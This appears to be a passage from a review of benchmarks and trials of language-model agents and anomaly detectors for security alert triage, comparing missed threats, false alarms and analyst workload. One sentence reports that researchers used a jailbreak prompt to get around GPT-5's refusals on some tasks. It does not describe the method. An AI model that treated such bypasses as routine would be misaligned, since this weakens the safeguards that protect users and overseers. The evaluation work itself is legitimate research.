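*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the work of a junior analyst. Its benchmark, SIABench, contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, and a separate set of 135 alerts. An agent plans an investigation, runs command-line tools on the evidence, summarises the output and continues until it has an answer.

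Eleven models investigated the incidents. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident but got every question right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in five.

The type of failure matters for deferral because software can easily detect when a model gives up and pass the question to a person. The older GPT-4o failed on 45% of the questions, but it gave up in more than half of those cases. GPT-5 failed on only 19%, but about three quarters of its failures were wrong answers. A stronger model may therefore fail less often, but a larger share of its failures may be hard to detect.

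Four models also classified the 135 alerts as real or false, using a recording of the network traffic. The alerts came from two public datasets, which the table combines.

| Model | Threats missed, of 55 | False alarms, of 80 harmless alerts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 98% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 | 69% |

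GPT-5 was the most accurate, but Claude missed two fewer threats. At the earlier prices, GPT-5's results would cost $7,040 and Claude's $3,220, but a difference of two threats could easily be chance. One dataset contributed only five threats, and all four models caught four of them, so the large differences in accuracy there came entirely from how the models classified harmless alerts.

These are strong results for models that newer ones have since replaced, but the task was easier than triage in a working centre. The evidence came with the alert, and no case depended on a local agreement or an employee's habits. The models had to choose between "true positive" and "false positive", and analysts' workload was not measured. GPT-5 refused some tasks, so Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules. In a live centre, such refusals would go to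 analysts and add to their work.

### A limit on harmless escalations

In a November 2026 study of a telecommunications company's alerts, Ghifiardi and Rachman compared their reinforcement learning policy with two methods for finding unusual alerts. An isolation forest scores an alert by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. An autoencoder learns to reproduce harmless alerts and gives a high score to any it reproduces badly. The strictest limit allowed at most 10% of the selected cases to be harmless.

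All three methods met this limit when they selected 32 clusters of similar alerts. The reported harmless share was 0% for reinforcement learning, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the isolation forest. The methods chose almost entirely different clusters, so the researchers suggest combining them.

However, the limit doesn't cover missed threats, so a centre that sets only this kind of limit can meet it by escalating a few obvious attacks. The isolation forest's top 50 alerts were all threats, but they made up only 0.1% of the threats in the data. Of its top 10,487 alerts, 96% were threats, but these were still only about a quarter of all threats. Even a perfect ranking would have found just 28% with that many reviews, so the number of reviews explains most of the low recall.

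The SIEM's classification field alone predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, better than the models did. The isolation forest and the autoencoder scored about 0.71 with that field among their inputs, and below 0.5, the score for random guessing, without it.

The researchers then gave four of the company's analysts sets of alerts without the models' scores or the original verdicts. The contents of these sets conflict with the main result. One set came from the reinforcement learning policy's top 32 clusters, which reportedly held no harmless alerts, but only 43% of the set's alerts were threats. Another contained the alerts on which that policy and the isolation forest agreed. The paper reports 100% precision for this overlap, but only 40% of the set's alerts were threats. Ghifiardi and Rachman do not explain the difference, so the reported harmless shares do not reliably indicate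 what analysts would find in their queue.

The analysts' answers are hard to interpret too. Three of them reviewed the same 2,000 randomly chosen alerts and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them, agreeing no more than they would by chance. The researchers conclude that unranked queues are hard to judge consistently. But the sessions lasted about 45 minutes, or about 1.4 seconds per alert, so haste is at least as likely an explanation. A test that hides the agent's verdict from reviewers also needs to give them time to investigate.

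The two anomaly detectors also failed at a second organisation, a government health agency with a different SIEM. About 66% of the agency's alerts were threats, but only 61% to 63% of the alerts the detectors selected were, so random selection would have worked better. Several of the fields the detectors relied on had no equivalent in the agency's SIEM. A good result at one centre is therefore weak evidence about another.

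### What the main systems have measured

Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only one tested its method in more than one environment, and nine used real alert data or a working security operations centre. They also found no public dataset that fully supports tests of alert prioritisation, which would need to include analysts' decisions and details of their investigations, and cover a long enough period to show change. The table compares the main systems and trials.

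| System | Data | Source of the "analyst" answers | Missed threats | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACT, Turcotte and colleagues | Six months of live alerts at Sophos | Sophos's analysts | 1.36%, from a sample of closures | 61% of alerts closed |
| REFINE, Chen and colleagues | 600 later alerts from one company | Analysts' everyday decisions | None for three alert types, 19% for the fourth | Only indirectly, through accuracy |
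| Elastic's agents | Cases from its own centre | Its analysts, who see the agent's verdict | No separate figure; 92% agreement overall | None reported |
| DeepCASE | 10.5 million events from 20 organisations | Existing labels | Under 0.001% of sequences rated too low | 87% classified automatically |
| Microsoft's phishing agent, Bono's trial | 93 prepared emails | Known answers, with 167 analysts taking part | 46% of planted errors left uncorrected | Malicious emails found per minute |
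| L2DHF | 12 simulated weeks of public network data | Dataset labels | Correct priorities by severity | Simulated minutes and deferrals per hour |
| AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 replayed alerts from a simulated company | Attack labels | 3.1% | 18.4% of alerts sent to analysts |
| SIABench agent, Jajodia and colleagues | 135 alerts from public network data | Dataset labels | 3 of 55 with GPT-5 | None |
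| Three models, Ghifiardi and Rachman | 74,909 alerts from one company | The company's analysts | About three quarters outside the isolation forest's top 10,487 | Harmless share of selected alerts |
| KL-PBD, Saketos and colleagues | Mathematics and medical questions | Correct answers | No threats in the data; counts wrong answers | Costs of reviews and waiting |
| Prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* | Six synthetic alerts | Preset labels | None | Simulated time per alert, down from 7.5 to 6 minutes |

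AACT has the best evidence on missed threats in a working queue, but it measures workload in alerts rather than minutes. Bono's trial timed real analysts, but each handled 25 emails and there was no queue. Only KL-PBD's results account for waiting, and it used answer keys from question sets in place of human experts. No system in the table has figures for all three of missed threats, analysts' minutes and waiting time on the same real alerts. These results also don't show how much a learned policy improves on using a rule's own history with the same analyst hours.

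Ghifiardi and Rachman plan a 30-day silent run that would fill part of this gap by measuring precision, recall and analysts' time per alert under live conditions. Measuring the agent's effect on waiting time would still require a trial in which analysts see its verdicts, because hidden verdicts can't shorten the queue.
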